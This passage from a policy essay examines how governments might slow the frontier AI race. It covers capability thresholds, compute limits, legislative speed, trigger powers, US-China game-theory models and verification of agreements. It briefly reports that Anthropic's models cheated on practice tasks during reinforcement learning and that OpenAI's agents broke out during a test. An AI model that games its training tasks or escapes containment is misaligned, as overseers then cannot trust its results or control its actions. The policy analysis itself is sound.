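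Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A company could do this by making its model less confident. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 50% every time. If the developer lowers this to 40% but keeps the correct word as the model's first choice, the perplexity rises from 2 to 2.5 and the model appears less capable. If the model always writes its first choice, it produces exactly the same text as before.

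A regulator might detect that trick, but Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put its computing power into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Anthropic's own models cheated on practice tasks during reinforcement learning in 2026, so a limit that pushed companies to do more of it could increase the danger.

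Regulators could measure computing power instead, since large data centres are hard to hide. But a limit on computing power may slow progress less than regulators expect. In Gan's scenario, halving the share of computing power that goes into capability research lengthens the critical period only from 18 months to 22, because the labs keep adding chips. Better training methods would weaken a fixed limit further.

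Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. This rule would need less measurement, because the regulator would only have to recognize a big advance and then count the days. A bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Officials would then have some of their own data before they had to set any limit.

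### Is government too slow?

Governments have been slow to bring AI laws into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it.

In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan took only seven weeks to turn the safety part of a 269-page draft into the FRONTIER Act. Eleven other bills from the package cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte calling it "a frustratingly slow process". Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January will have to start again.

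*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", and the Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. In Gan's scenario, the whole critical period lasts 18 months if the labs race. Half the progress in that period comes in the last three months, so a regulator who judged the pace by the first year would badly underestimate what was coming.

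The objection that governments lack expertise is also serious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory testing will be effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. In June CAISI lacked even a basis in statute. The policy researcher Nat Purser told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight also gets harder as models improve, because it becomes more difficult to understand why they act as they do.

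Governments compete with AI companies for people who can do this work. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Legislators can also misjudge the problem. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The details in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggest that the bill wouldn't have covered the break-in that prompted it. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but OpenAI's agents broke out during a test and used an unreleased model.

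Some of these problems apply less to a small regulator with a narrow job. There are only about five frontier labs in the United States, so the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

### Powers that wait for a trigger

Legislators can give a regulator powers in advance that it can use only when a model crosses a threshold. The regulator can then act without waiting for another law, and legislators don't have to predict when a danger will arrive.

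The fifth of Amodei's November principles would let the authorities stop a model's training or release if it reached a certain level of capability without the matching safeguards, Mynavi News reports. They could also extend the 60- to 90-day wait. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt development almost as soon as the bill became law, long before most of its other rules took effect.

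A threshold based on computing power may go out of date as training methods improve, so it makes sense that the EU can adjust its own without passing a new law. Somebody also has to notice when a model crosses the threshold, and Williams and Freund's criticism of Anthropic's old policy suggests that companies may prefer not to. This is a good reason to put evaluators inside the companies before anyone needs the emergency powers.

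A government can act quickly with powers it already has, as the Trump administration did in June 2026. It used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By the end of the month it had lifted the controls on Anthropic. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the controls' legal basis and that a legal technology company sued.

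The government acted fast enough in that case. But companies couldn't know in advance what would lead it to intervene or what they had to do to satisfy it. A law with a published threshold and a right of appeal could be almost as fast and much more predictable.

### What has changed so far

The June controls are the clearest case of a government changing what frontier developers did. For a few weeks they affected who could use the models, but they didn't limit how fast Anthropic could develop its next one.

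The effect of the disclosure laws is harder to measure. Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so the existence of a framework now is weak evidence that SB 53 had any effect. Anthropic did write a separate compliance framework for the California law alongside its own safety policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the regulator and another for real use. SB 53, already in force, didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

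It is also early to judge whether these measures slow the race. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August, New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the first deadline under the Accord is still weeks away. The training delays companies have announced so far were voluntary. Anthropic says it will extend the delay to its next model beyond January if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then.

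## Rival states: the objection that regulation hands the lead to others

An American law can slow OpenAI and Anthropic, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of China's leading AI companies. At most it can restrict what they sell in the United States. If the winner of a race between states gains lasting power over the loser, a country that slows its own companies may only let a rival win and build the dangerous system, perhaps with less care. A government that believes this won't regulate, however strong the domestic case for regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond a single state's borders.

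### What the two governments say

The Trump administration made this argument repeatedly in autumn 2026. After a September summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed it was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to a column in The New Indian Express. Amodei shares some of this fear. His plan for slower development keeps the limits on selling advanced chips to China so that American companies can slow down without falling behind.

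China's foreign ministry responded to him by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

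Beijing rejects outside limits on development but enforces strict AI rules at home, as Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* points out. China evidently doesn't think it has to drop all regulation to compete. But its rules mainly cover public content and the security of AI systems, so they may do little to slow the growth of capabilities.

The September summit produced an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither step limits how fast the two countries develop AI.

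### The same game between states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two states that each choose once between developing AGI carefully and developing it faster with less work on reducing risks. Exactly one state will build AGI and get *A*, while the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful state's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

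Take invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 25% and *c* = 10. The American payoff comes first.

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **US accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with governments in place of companies. In this model, an American rule that made US companies careful while China accelerated would cut the American payoff from 50 to 30. It wouldn't reduce the danger, because one reckless state is enough to cause all of it.

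Both states accelerate whenever

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is 20 here. If *c* were 30, a state that accelerated against a careful rival would get 50 instead of 60, so the game would be an assurance game. But no value of *c* makes care the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the careful state loses *c* anyway.

That result assumes that two reckless states are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. A second reckless state probably does add danger. If it added more than 20 to the cost in this example, each state would do better to be careful even against a reckless rival.

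### When one state is ahead

The two states in that model are equals, whereas Roussel and colleagues let one lead. As before, *C* is the harm from losing control divided by the value of a safe victory. Their formulas give the following thresholds when the winner takes everything and luck has little effect.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race if *C* is below | Between the two thresholds | Both pause if *C* is above |
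|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | 1.6 | Assurance game | 8.9 |
| 80% | 2.9 | Leader pauses, rival races | 3.1 |
| 90% | 1.0 | Leader pauses, rival races | 3.7 |

Suppose *C* is 5. Two equal states might pause or race, depending on whether they trust each other. If one has a clear lead, it can stop regardless of what the other does, and the other's best reply is then to stop too. A lead can therefore make a mutual pause easier to reach. If *C* is 2, however, a state with a 90% chance would pause alone while its rival raced to overtake it.

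The New Indian Express column argues that Amodei's plan assumes this last situation, and that the situation ends when the rival becomes more afraid of a disaster, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas partly support this, since a bigger lead gives the rival slightly more reason to race. But a bigger lead also makes the rival less likely to win. The risk of disaster is 15% if both race. If the leader pauses and the rival races, the risk is 8% when the leader's chance in the table is 80%, and 5% when that chance is 90%. So chip controls can make it safer for the leader to pause, even if they don't persuade the rival to pause.

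The appeal of a pause also depends on what governments believe about the prize. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds for two equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A president who says "whoever wins AI, wins" is assuming the loser keeps nothing, the assumption least favourable to a pause. Roussel and colleagues also find that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive. But in their formulas somebody always wins, so the doubt only adds luck to the contest.

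They think governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. The trend isn't steady, since Trump called such fears a "hoax" in September 2026.

Both models also assume that the two states want the same thing. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to achieve AGI. If so, the United States may be racing toward a goal that China is mostly not pursuing. But Chinese companies may have other goals. In 2025, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment. Beijing could also change its aims if it saw the United States racing, which is one reason *Against racing to AGI* gives for not starting a race.

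### How big is the American lead?

Most estimates from late 2026 put Chinese models several months behind, but the figures depend on what people measure.

- The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months between public releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months, because American companies hold their best models back for longer.
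- A joint American and British government assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.
- On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese one 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that a gap of three to six months could grow to nine as the United States tightens its controls.
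- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record.

A small percentage gap can still represent months of work, especially on a test where every good model scores highly. But the United States can be ahead in capability and still lose customers to cheaper Chinese models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a Chinese model.

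### How much delay could the lead pay for?

If the United States is seven months ahead, it could in principle spend some of those months on safety. ChinaTalk argues that it could spend more of them than people usually think, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. They train on the answers of American models (distillation), buy training data once it gets cheaper, and copy methods American companies have already shown to work.

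The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes about half of it, leaving about seven. At that rate, a rule that halved the American labs' computing power would shorten their lead by a little over three months, or about half of what remains. As the Chinese companies got closer, they would have less to copy, so they would probably slow down before overtaking the American labs.

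Longer testing before release might shrink the American lead even less. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait another six months to learn from it, so the gap between the best models in each country's labs might hardly change. But such a rule wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities or prevent an accident inside a lab. It would also hold Chinese companies back less if American ones had already stopped most of the copying. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

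A seven-month American lead would cover two or three of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei proposes, even if China never slowed down. But in Gan's scenario, the slowdown that reduces risk most takes more than four years longer than racing, and no estimate of the American lead comes close to that. A national rule can provide some safety, but a slowdown lasting years would need China's agreement or a much larger lead.

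Even a modest national rule would remove much of the pressure to race. OpenAI's closest rivals are Anthropic and Google, not China's Moonshot, and one American law could bind all three American companies.

The harder problem may be getting a government to use any of its lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation, because there is always some measure on which China looks strong. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI.

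Trump's remarks in September fit this pattern. He cited a lead of a year or more as a reason not to slow down, but a lead that large would give the United States room to slow down and still stay ahead. Congress could make the argument harder to extend indefinitely by writing into law how large a lead is enough and who measures it.

### Disasters and short leads

Another reply to the objection is that a country that wins the race and then loses control of its AI has gained nothing. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the race itself could start a war. A state that believes its rival is about to gain permanent dominance has a reason to attack first. Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study, but this argument weakens the case for an early pause more than the case for testing existing models.

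Fear of an AI disaster restrains a government only if it fears the disaster more than losing the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people said "better dead than red" during the Cold War.

Tan shows how fear can even encourage racing. Suppose each state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. Each then expects to lose 100 less if it goes first than if its rival does, apart from the value of the prize. Both states can act on these beliefs even though they can't both be right.

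In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) questions whether a lead in AI lasts. AI capabilities spread so quickly that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gives up safety rules to stay ahead may therefore lose its lead anyway and still face the added risk. However, the gap seems to have grown since then, and even a few months' lead could matter enormously if AI soon speeds up AI research. But if capabilities do spread quickly, a country that slows down and falls behind can catch up by copying, which makes caution less risky.

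Abiri also argues that well-designed rules do little to hold back innovation and sometimes help it, as environmental standards did in the car industry. That is a reasonable defence of compulsory testing or clear liability, but not of limits on capability growth, because those are meant to slow companies down.

### What states could agree on and check

The Times of Israel reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release is harder, a speed limit on AI that improves itself is harder still, and a general pause is the hardest.

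The ban is easier mainly because neither government wants terrorists to get help from its models, so neither has much to gain by breaking the agreement. It may be no easier to check, since a state that secretly used AI in its own weapons programme would be very hard to catch. Cheating on a speed limit is also hard to detect, and governments would be tempted to do it.

Amodei cites the cold war treaties that capped the number of missiles as a precedent for the speed limit. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The New Indian Express column replies that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can see from outside how fast an AI is improving. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and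 under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

States could count chips instead, but they would have to know where all the chips are. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House has said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is right, an inspector who counted only the chips in China would have missed them. Export controls help preserve the American lead, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to hide the computing power that an agreement would have to measure.

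Inspectors wouldn't have to catch cheating at once, but they would have to catch it sooner if AI developed faster. Abraham and colleagues also let their two states choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Assume that each state would respond to cheating by accelerating permanently, and that care and speed bring equal benefits in the meantime. With the numbers in the table above, both states stay careful if the chance that AGI arrives before anyone notices the cheating is below 50%. If the shared cost is 5 instead of 10, the chance has to be below 25%.

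They could do that best from inside the data centres and labs, where they could see what the computers were doing. Trump ruled out that kind of access in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters.
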